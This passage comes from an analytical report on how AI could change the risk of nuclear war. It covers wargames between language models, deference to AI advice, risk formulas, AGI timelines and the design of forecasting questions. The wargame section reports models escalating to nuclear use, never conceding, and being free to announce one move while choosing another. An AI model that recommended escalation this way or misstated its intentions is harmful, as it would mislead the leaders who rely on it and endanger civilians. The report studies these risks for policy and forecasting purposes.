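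Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from the same 30 options. Payne scored each option to measure escalation, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The scores ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for an attack on the capital and population centres. Between these were a return to pre-crisis positions (0), nuclear signalling (125), a tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450) and a threat to destroy cities (850). Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

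Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy. The table gives the share of those appearances in which it reached each level at least once:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
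| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule about accidents caused the other two. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of the six without a deadline.

### Signalling or use?

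Press accounts differ on whether 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear threats or nuclear use. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is about threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the rate of use, and Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives both versions.

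The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side reached 450 or higher, the level that Payne calls tactical use, in 20 of the 21. The one game without tactical use must be the one between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

The figure for use is probably somewhat too high, because every option from 450 up counts as use, including those at 850 and 950, in which a state threatens or prepares a strategic attack but fires nothing. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat without its full effect, which the rules gave it only after someone had used a tactical weapon. If those were three separate games and no weapon was fired in any of them, the count would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

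The success rate of nuclear threats has also been reported inconsistently. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, states that opponents de-escalate 25 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper it summarises, that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including signals, and the rate after tactical use is 18 per cent in one passage and 14 per cent in another.

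### Rules that favoured escalation

Each move at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced it with a move one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and affected roughly one nuclear-level move in six. GPT-5.2's two strategic wars resulted from accidents, after it chose a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other. Any accident from 950 leads to strategic war because only one rung is left.

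Critics object that the rule could only push moves upwards. Real failures can also prevent escalation, as when an order does not arrive or an officer like Petrov declines to pass on an alarm. The rule may also have inflated the tactical figure, since a model that chose a nuclear threat (350) could end up using a weapon (450). Payne does not say how many of the 20 games would have stayed below that level without accidents.

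The scoring also rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but players lost nothing for civilian deaths, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic war on the same turn. Until a player used a tactical weapon, a threat to destroy cities earned no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat, so using a tactical weapon made later threats to destroy cities more valuable. In one scenario, both players were told in their briefing that success required "decisive nuclear action".

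Payne does not appear to have replied directly to these criticisms. In the paper, Payne defends the accidents as a way to simulate miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure, and reports that both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars were accidental. Payne also answers the related complaint that the Cold War setting primed the models, pointing out that they behaved very differently when given the same briefings. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the rules alone produced the results. But GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use rose from one in six to eight in eight when the scenario had a deadline, so the set-up mattered a great deal. Payne accepts that the effect of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

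League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested a different set-up at Lawrence Livermore. Their AI players managed a border dispute between two nuclear powers, set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear strikes only when that side received an explicit order to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the goals or the menu explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one fixed model a few hundred times and varying the two separately. More runs would measure a model's bias more precisely but would not remove it.

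Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models escalate because of their training text instead. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. If League and Dawson are right, the risk in a real crisis depends on the goals that a state gives its AI, but if Panda and Reddie are right, an AI adviser might lean towards escalation whatever its instructions. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would control a nuclear conflict. Payne largely agrees that nobody is about to give a chatbot launch codes, but thinks the results matter because models are starting to advise human strategists. The models' effect then depends on whether people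 take the advice.

### How often people defer to a machine

Tao tested this in an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. The 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

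Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI. Of those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1 per cent launched, about the same share as without AI.

This gives a very uncertain multiplier of about 3.6. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. Those counts would give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 12 for the multiplier. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant expertise. No group got the same advice from a human, so the result may reflect deference to any confident adviser. Tao thinks the effect on real leaders could be smaller, because they would think harder and be more reluctant to launch, or larger, because they would be under stress, have had months of good experience with the system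 and face data too complex to check.

Research in other fields suggests that experts defer less to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All the participants in the four were experts doing tasks that suited their knowledge, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed clear automation bias only about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.

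Predicting an attack may be harder than reading a tissue sample, however, and people tend to defer more when predictions are difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A president with a few minutes to question a warning system would face an extreme form of that problem.

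### From a laboratory rate to a yearly probability

Suppose that AI advisers recommended nuclear use in every crisis, slightly more often than the 95 per cent in Payne's games. The number of crises in which this advice caused nuclear use would still depend on three probabilities:

added risk per crisis = chance that the advice reaches the leader × chance that the leader then uses nuclear weapons × chance that the leader would not have done so without the advice

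Illustrative values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.01, so an AI adviser that always recommends nuclear use would cause nuclear use in one crisis out of 100. If crises occur at 2 per cent a year, the rate that Barrett and colleagues thought most likely for the United States and Russia, the added risk is 0.02 per cent a year. Even if every such use became a catastrophe, that would be about a twelfth of the total in the worked example of the channel calculation. If the AI recommended nuclear use in only one crisis in 20, the added risk would be 20 times smaller.

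A small added risk can still mean a large multiplier, because nuclear use may be very rare without AI. The three probabilities also imply how rare it is. If a fifth of the leaders who receive the advice use nuclear weapons, and nine-tenths of those would have done so anyway, then leaders without AI use nuclear weapons in 18 per cent of crises. Few people would accept so high a rate. The table compares these values with two alternatives, assuming that leaders who receive no AI advice carry the same underlying risk:

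| Advice reaches leader | Leader uses nuclear weapons | Would not have done so without the advice | Added uses per 100 crises | Uses per 100 crises without AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 18 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Someone who thinks leaders would almost never use nuclear weapons on their own can therefore keep the 0.2 and expect a small effect only if they also believe leaders would nearly always reject the advice, as in the last row.

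Experiments can help estimate the two probabilities that concern the leader's decision. Among Tao's participants with a reliable AI, 31 per cent launched, and about 72 per cent of those launches would not have happened without the advice, so the advice changed the decision of about 23 per cent of these participants. The illustrative values imply 2 per cent, which is right only if leaders are about 11 times harder to sway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a design that could measure such changes more directly. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public classify aircraft as friendly or enemy, receive a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and can then revise their answer. Recording both answers shows who changed their mind, and the human analyst provides the comparison that Tao's experiment lacked. Experiments cannot measure how often AI advice would reach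 a leader, because that depends on procedures that governments keep secret.

A multiplier for false alarms must also count the cases where the AI is right. Suppose that warning software wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, and that leaders are then 3.6 times as likely to launch. If the software has no effect on the other nine, the multiplier for launches on false alarms is 0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.26. If it correctly dismisses those nine and this halves the chance of a launch, the multiplier is 0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.81, so AI makes such launches less likely. Tao measured how far people follow a false warning, but not how much a correct reassurance would restrain them when other evidence looked alarming.

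## How the share depends on when advanced AI arrives

The share depends on when advanced AI arrives as well as on how much it multiplies the yearly risk of nuclear war, because the multiplier applies only once that AI exists. AI that triples the yearly risk but arrives in 2090 has little time to cause a war before 2100.

### A lasting change in the yearly risk

Suppose a forecast covers the next H years, and without advanced AI the risk is a constant h per year. From year T onwards, AI multiplies that risk by m. Over the whole period the risk without advanced AI is about h × H. With it, the risk is h in each of the first T years and m × h in each of the remaining H − T years, which adds up to h × (T + m(H − T)). Subtracting one total from the other and dividing by the total with AI makes h cancel:

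AI-attributable share = (m − 1)(H − T) ÷ (T + m(H − T))

For a forecast that runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, H is 74. If AI triples the risk after five years, the share is (2 × 69) ÷ (5 + 3 × 69), or 65 per cent. The table gives the share for other dates and multipliers. The median expert's answer about AI in NC3 in the 2024 survey implied a multiplier of 1.25. A multiplier of 0.7 means that AI lowers the risk.

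| Multiplier | To 2045, AI after 5 years | To 2045, after 15 years | To 2100, after 5 years | To 2100, after 25 years | To 2100, after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −28% | −7% | −39% | −25% | −11% |
| 1.25 | 16% | 5% | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 65% | 57% | 39% |

With a multiplier of 3, delaying advanced AI by 20 years takes only 8 percentage points off the share to 2100, while a 10-year delay halves the share to 2045. Lowering the multiplier to 1.25 usually matters more than either delay, and cuts the share to 2100 from 65 to 19 per cent. The arrival date does not affect whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely, so learning more about timelines would not settle a disagreement about that.

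The formula is accurate only for small risks. If the risk without advanced AI were 0.25 per cent a year, the 65 per cent figure would fall to about 59 per cent, because in some of the futures where AI causes a war, a different war would have happened by 2100 anyway.

Allison and Herzog's model of secret weapons programmes shows a similar effect. In their slowest scenario, the technology for hiding a programme overtakes the technology for detecting one after 6.3 years, so nearly all the risk falls in the last 3.7 years of the decade, and the probability of an undetected programme is only 16 per cent. If hiding overtook detection two years later, the probability would be about half that. Large early improvements in monitoring cut the ten-year risk by about 98 per cent in their model, so the order in which advances arrive matters as well as their speed.

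### A danger that passes

AI might raise the risk only for a while, since Horowitz and the participants in the RAND workshops both expected the early period of a new technology to be the most dangerous. If the multiplier lasts w years and then returns to 1, the extra risk is h × (m − 1) × w, and the share is:

AI-attributable share = (m − 1)w ÷ (H + (m − 1)w)

If advanced AI triples the annual risk of nuclear war for ten years, it accounts for 20 ÷ 94, or 21 per cent, of the risk to 2100. This share is the same whether the ten years begin in 2030 or 2080, because both periods end before 2100. For the period to 2045, the share is 51 per cent if the ten years begin by the end of 2035. If they begin at the end of 2041, only four of them fall within the period and the share is 30 per cent.

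How long the danger lasts depends partly on how quickly states can repair what AI has weakened. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, the next American missile submarine. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up the search, an attacker might find new ways to defeat such systems faster than the defender can rebuild them. A tripling that lasted 30 years would account for 45 per cent of the risk to 2100, rather than 21 per cent.

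### Which date counts

T in the formula is the year when AI starts to change the risk of nuclear war. Forecasters more often predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The two dates could be far apart.

AI could change the risk well before AGI, because leaders may rely too much on systems that fall short of superintelligence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns. Suppose today's AI already makes the risk 1.25 times what it would be without AI, and more advanced AI makes it three times as high after 15 years. AI's share of the risk to 2045 is then 38 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if today's AI had no effect. Fear of a rival's AI could also raise the risk before AGI arrives. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers of rapid development, and an attack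 meant to stop a rival from building AGI would have to come before the rival succeeded.

Other effects would come later than AGI because countries would first have to build the weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, one of the few sources to give a date, argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a lead in AI could then realistically attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030 and immediately tripled the risk of nuclear war, its share of the risk to 2045 would be 61 per cent. If the increase came ten years later, because the necessary sensors and missiles took that long to build, the share would be 34 per cent.

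### What the 2022 forecasters expected of AI

The participants in the 2022 tournament forecast AI as well as nuclear war, so their timelines are known. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares three questions. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. Another asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out. After the tournament, a survey asked for the probability by 2070 of AGI in a stronger sense, such as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. These are the medians:

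| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Date of "advanced AI" | AGI by 2070 (later survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 | 25% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 | 20% |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and nine gave a date for advanced AI. Hadshar also finds the answers inconsistent. About 26 per cent of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50 per cent or more, but about 38 per cent agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

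The inconsistency affects what can be inferred from the flat yearly risk in the tournament's nuclear forecasts. If a superforecaster thought that AGI would triple the danger of nuclear war, the Bostrom dates imply that their forecast of yearly risk should have been about 60 per cent higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. On the later survey's figure of 13 per cent by 2070, it should have been only about 17 per cent higher, and a modest decline in other dangers could hide that increase. So the flat rate is decent evidence against a belief in a large multiplier only if superforecasters expected AGI as early as their answers about Bostrom suggest.

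### What forecasters expect now

Timelines have shortened since then, though not by the same amount for everyone. In April and May 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If they do, the median expert expects agreement by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. To count as AGI under the panel's definition, AI must outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

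The 2050 median applies only if the panel eventually agrees, so the overall chance that it agrees by then is about 40 per cent, and this reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree, with a median of 2047. That implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2047, roughly double the chance superforecasters gave in 2022 that Bostrom would agree by 2050, although the definitions differ.

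The panel question also concerns what panellists will say, which may lag behind what AI can do. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question on similar grounds. Experts had forecast what percentage of panellists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the organisers first reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the average forecast as 23 per cent. But if it were certain that exactly 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid", the chance that most would choose it is zero.

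People who follow AI professionally often expect it sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought this was probably the better part of a decade away. His reasons, given in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), are AI's sudden success in mathematics and the similarity between mathematics and the problems in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government arriving within a year, if nobody slows development.

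In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the same chance above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making large improvements to its own design without more computers or data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2027 and progress to accelerate after that.

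Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have shifted both earlier and later. In 2020, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026 the median date was 2033, though according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that was two years later than a year before. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

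These timelines can be used in the first formula. Where forecasters give a spread of dates, the average number of years left after AI arrives replaces H − T. If the probability of arrival rises evenly between the dates they gave, that average is 37 of the 74 years to 2100 for the 2026 expert panel, and 26 for the 2022 superforecasters' answers about Bostrom. The table assumes that AGI changes the nuclear risk as soon as it arrives and that the change lasts.

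| AI timeline | Share to 2045, multiplier 1.25 | Share to 2045, multiplier 3 | Share to 2100, multiplier 1.25 | Share to 2100, multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters | 2% | 12% | 8% | 41% |
| 2026 expert panel | 4% | 23% | 11% | 50% |
| Arrival at the end of 2040 | 6% | 34% | 17% | 62% |
| Arrival at the end of 2030 | 16% | 61% | 19% | 65% |

For people who expect AGI to triple the risk of nuclear war, AGI's share of the risk through 2045 ranges from 12 to 61 per cent, depending on when they expect it to arrive. Most of that range comes from disagreement about the next 15 years. The share through 2100 varies much less.

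### Should the older nuclear forecasts rise?

One reason to raise these estimates is that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI later achieved on four tests, and the experts gave 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent to one of those results, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

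Forecasts made since then have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025, the median member of the expert panel expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the past 18 months. Forecasters who included AI in their estimates of nuclear war, but expected it decades too late, gave it too little weight.

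By the formula, a superforecaster who believed that advanced AI triples the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and who now replaces the 2022 arrival dates with the expert panel's, should raise their estimate of the risk between now and 2100 by about 17 per cent. If they instead assumed arrival at the end of 2030, they should raise it by about 70 per cent. With a multiplier of 1.25 instead of 3, the two increases are 3 and 14 per cent. For a forecast that ends in 2045, switching from the 2022 dates to 2030 with a multiplier of 3 would more than double the estimate.

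However, these corrections apply only to forecasters who expected AI to raise the risk of nuclear war (a multiplier above 1), and the flat yearly risk in the 2022 forecasts gives little sign that most did. Those who considered AI carefully and expected its harms and benefits to cancel have no reason to change their forecasts because AI arrives earlier than expected. Those who expected AI to prevent wars should lower theirs. Those who never considered AI need to add a multiplier, but they can't learn its size from news about AI progress.

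AI's test scores may also overstate its effect on the nuclear balance, because better software does not remove the physical obstacles to finding and hitting hidden forces. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* notes that the owners of mobile missiles can make the search harder with decoys, tunnels and movement at night. A writer in Lawfare considers it possible but "far from obvious" that AGI could easily destroy such arsenals, since missiles can run on technology from the 1950s and submarines can stay submerged indefinitely. In a partial parallel, Todd underestimated AI's abilities but correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Armed forces do not obviously change faster than companies, although a frightened government might.

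The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions, some of which were about AI, and their estimates of long-run risks, so being right about AI is a poor guide to who is right about catastrophe. A correction of 17 per cent is also small compared with the differences between surveys. Williams and colleagues list a 2015 poll of 50 national security experts that implies a risk of 0.45 per cent a year for a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. The 2022 nuclear experts' estimates imply a risk of 0.11 to 0.12 per cent a year for a catastrophe about ten times as deadly.

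On balance, if advanced AI arrives sooner than expected, that justifies a small increase in the long-range forecasts of people who already thought AI dangerous. It justifies a large increase only in short-range forecasts that assume AI multiplies the risk of nuclear war by a large factor. It is not a good reason to raise a published median by a fixed percentage, because the forecasters behind that median would revise their estimates by different amounts and in different directions.

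### Estimates without a timeline

Published estimates rarely include the information needed for such a revision. The nuclear questions of 2022 and 2024 included no AI timeline, and neither did the older surveys that Williams and colleagues list, which go back to 1988. RAND's workshops looked ahead to 2040 but did not specify how capable AI would be by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios are an exception, but they cover catastrophes of every kind, not only nuclear war.

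Unless experts say when they expect advanced AI to arrive, the same estimate can reflect quite different beliefs. Two experts might each attribute 30 per cent of the risk of nuclear war through 2045 to advanced AI, though one expects it to triple the danger from the end of 2041 and the other expects it to raise the danger by 57 per cent from the end of 2031. If advanced AI arrived at the end of 2031, the first expert should double the estimate to 60 per cent, and the second should leave it at 30.

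## Writing forecasting questions about AI in nuclear incidents

Estimates are easier to compare when respondents state an AI timeline, but nobody can yet check them. Checking a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer to a question is yes or no. These criteria are hard to write for AI and nuclear weapons because governments keep the facts secret, incidents are rare, officials and historians dispute their causes, and people disagree about when AI counts as involved.

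### Secrecy

In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology and the forecasting site Metaculus put questions about AI in NC3 to a team drawn from the most accurate 2 per cent of the site's users. Forecasters estimated the probability that the United States, and separately China, would build an artificial neural network into its NC3 by 1 January 2028, according to credible public reporting as of 1 January 2038 (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues 2022, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*). To count, the network had to be essential to one of several tasks, such as planning missile trajectories, selecting targets or removing noise from signals. It could work alongside older software that checked its output.

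The median was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Yet the forecasters generally thought China more likely to do it, because Beijing has made AI a strategic priority and has fewer old systems to replace. One forecaster's figures show how both can be true:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts a neural network in NC3 by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| This becomes public by 2038, if it happens | 35% | 15% |
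| The question comes out yes | 21% | 10.5% |
| The country adopted one anyway, if the question comes out no | 49% | 66% |

The third row is the product of the first two, and it reverses their ranking. The last row shows that a "no" would be weak evidence against adoption. No report of American adoption appears in 79 of 100 futures, but the United States has a neural network in its NC3 in 39 of those 79. After ten years without a report of Chinese adoption, this forecaster would still think adoption more likely than not.

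The same gap affected other questions in the project. Forecasters gave an 8 per cent chance that China would conduct a nuclear test by 2028, but generally believed the true probability was higher and that the public might never learn of a test.

The answer to the NC3 question could also already be yes without being publicly known. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop broadly agreed that AI is part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing, which includes removing noise. To settle the question, though, someone would have to establish which country's system uses the AI, that the software is a neural network, and that it is essential.

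Questions about public documents avoid this problem. In Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm…* (2021), forecasters gave a 78 per cent chance that the next official statement of American nuclear policy would reserve decisions on nuclear use for humans. The question resolved yes in October 2022. The 2024 survey's question about promises of human control has the same advantage. Williams and colleagues gave a sentence from a joint American, British and French statement as an example of one that would qualify, and ruled out secret agreements. A qualifying statement must explicitly affirm human control but need not mention AI.

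Such questions measure what governments say. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers the matching American and Chinese statements of 2024 a diplomatic win, but says that putting them into practice would require understanding how each military uses AI, which is "a well-kept secret".

### Rarity

Nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises, so forecasters lack the data they usually calibrate against, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out. Waiting for the outcome would not help much. In the 2024 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths) by 2045, and the median expert gave 5 per cent. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the evidence will favour the superforecaster's estimate by a ratio of only 99 to 95.

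Near misses are more common, but nobody has agreed on a definition of one. Williams and colleagues gave their participants six published lists:

| Compiler | Incidents | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Files | 20 | 1956–1995 | 2 years |
| Future of Life Institute | 24 | 1956–2016 | 2.5 years |
| Wikipedia | 20 | 1956–2007 | 2.6 years |
| Chatham House | 12 | 1962–2002 | 3.3 years |
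| Union of Concerned Scientists | 13 (US and Russia only) | 1960–2010 | 3.8 years |
| Bruno Tertrais | 3 | 1945–2017 | 24 years |

Tertrais, a French strategist, counted only cases in which somebody "very seriously considered" using nuclear weapons. If incidents occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 is 86 per cent based on the Nuclear Files list and 15 per cent based on the Tertrais list. A forecast of whether there will be a "close call" by then therefore depends mostly on which list the question's organisers have in mind.

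Detonations are easier to define, but the wording still matters. *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated somewhere in the world?* (2025), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, counts any detonation, whether a test, an accident, a warning or an attack. Users gave it 29 per cent in December 2025. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave 2 per cent to a detonation other than a test before 2027, and 5 per cent to one before 2030. The difference between the two sites' forecasts for the period before 2027 must come mostly from tests. *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, excludes accidents and retaliation as well as tests. It stood at 2 per cent in May 2026. A launch on a false alarm might not count there, because the government responsible would have believed it was retaliating.

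Questions about unlikely events also need a scale that allows very low answers. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on forecasts from March 2022, most questions accepted only answers from 1 to 99 per cent, although many forecasters believed the true probability was below 1 per cent. The one question that allowed lower answers was on a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia that year, and its median forecast was 0.35 per cent. A question about AI's part in such an event would need to allow even lower answers.

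Betting for real money might attract more careful forecasts, but it offends people. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* describes how the betting site removed the bet within hours, after close to a million dollars of trading.

### Disputed causes

If a nuclear weapon exploded, the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization would probably detect it. The reason for the explosion would be harder to establish. Williams and colleagues used these rules for detonations other than tests:

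| Type | When the question comes out yes |
|---|---|
| Accidental | The responsible party says it was an accident, or nobody admits responsibility |
| Inadvertent | The responsible party says it acted on a misreading of events, or most of an expert panel thinks so |
| Deliberate | The responsible party does not publicly call it accidental or inadvertent |

The categories overlap. If terrorists set off a bomb and never claimed it, the explosion would count as accidental, and also as deliberate because they had not called it an accident. If a government launched on a false alarm and refused to admit it, the panel could find the launch inadvertent, but it would also count as deliberate because the government had not admitted the mistake. A government that attacked on purpose could also claim a malfunction to avoid retaliation, and under the first rule that claim would be enough for the attack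 to count as accidental.

None of these rules would identify AI as the cause. A launch prompted by faulty machine learning and one prompted by a research rocket would both count as inadvertent.

The survey's question about whether missile submarines have become significantly less reliable for a second strike is decided entirely by the votes of a panel of at least five experts. The organisers illustrate "significantly" by saying that a drop to 75 per cent of the earlier confidence would count and a drop to 95 per cent would not, which leaves panellists to judge values in between, such as 85 per cent. The headline refers to better detection and tracking, but the detailed rules also accept other technologies. The experts could therefore vote yes because of better sensors or faster underwater communications, and the result would not show whether AI played a part.

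Even public events can be hard to classify. The 2022 project included a question on whether China would use force in contested territory. When forecasters looked for precedents, they debated at length how to count the 2020 clash with India in the Galwan Valley, because public information did not show exactly where it happened or whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control.

### What counts as AI involvement

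The closest open questions link AI to war or deterrence, not to a particular nuclear incident. On Metaculus, the user will_aldred posted *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). In October 2025, 34 forecasters put the probability at 30 per cent, and forecasters on a companion question put the chance of a third world war within five years of AGI at 8 per cent. The deterrence question closes at the start of 2036, so unless the organisers extend it, it will cover the full five years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031.

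Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* concerns whether any country will threaten or commit aggression before 2030 because of an AI race. Its market probability was 59 per cent in autumn 2025. A threat has to be explicit and come from someone able to carry it out, such as a head of state. The cause is judged by the reason officials give, which makes the question easier to settle. But an attack driven by fear of a rival's AI would probably not count if the government gave another reason.

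At the opposite extreme, Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* defines AI by its architecture. The system must be a transformer or similar model, choose its own target and strike without a human giving the final command. The question also includes a provision for systems whose design is classified. It stood at 11 per cent in March 2026, after very little trading. Applied to nuclear weapons, this definition would exclude every launch that a president ordered on an AI system's advice.

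A standing panel could apply a looser definition case by case. Many of the questions in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council" to make such subjective judgments. Forecasters would then have to predict the council's decisions as well as the events themselves, but that may be better than a precise rule that misses most of what matters.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

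Some useful questions will never have a verifiable answer, such as how likely nuclear war would be in a world without AI. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes another difficulty, which affects questions about catastrophes. Forecasters don't expect to collect a prize after a global disaster, so paying them for accuracy gives them no reason to report the risk of one.

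Both the 2022 tournament and the 2024 survey used reciprocal scoring. In the original version, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters with good records form two independent teams, and each person competes for a prize by predicting the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question seriously does best by doing the same.

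The method can also reward forecasters who make little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many will die in pandemics over the next century. They would win the full prize if they all answered zero, all answered 100 million after a quick search, or all answered 500 million after careful modelling. But if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer, they can win the full prize only by giving that answer.

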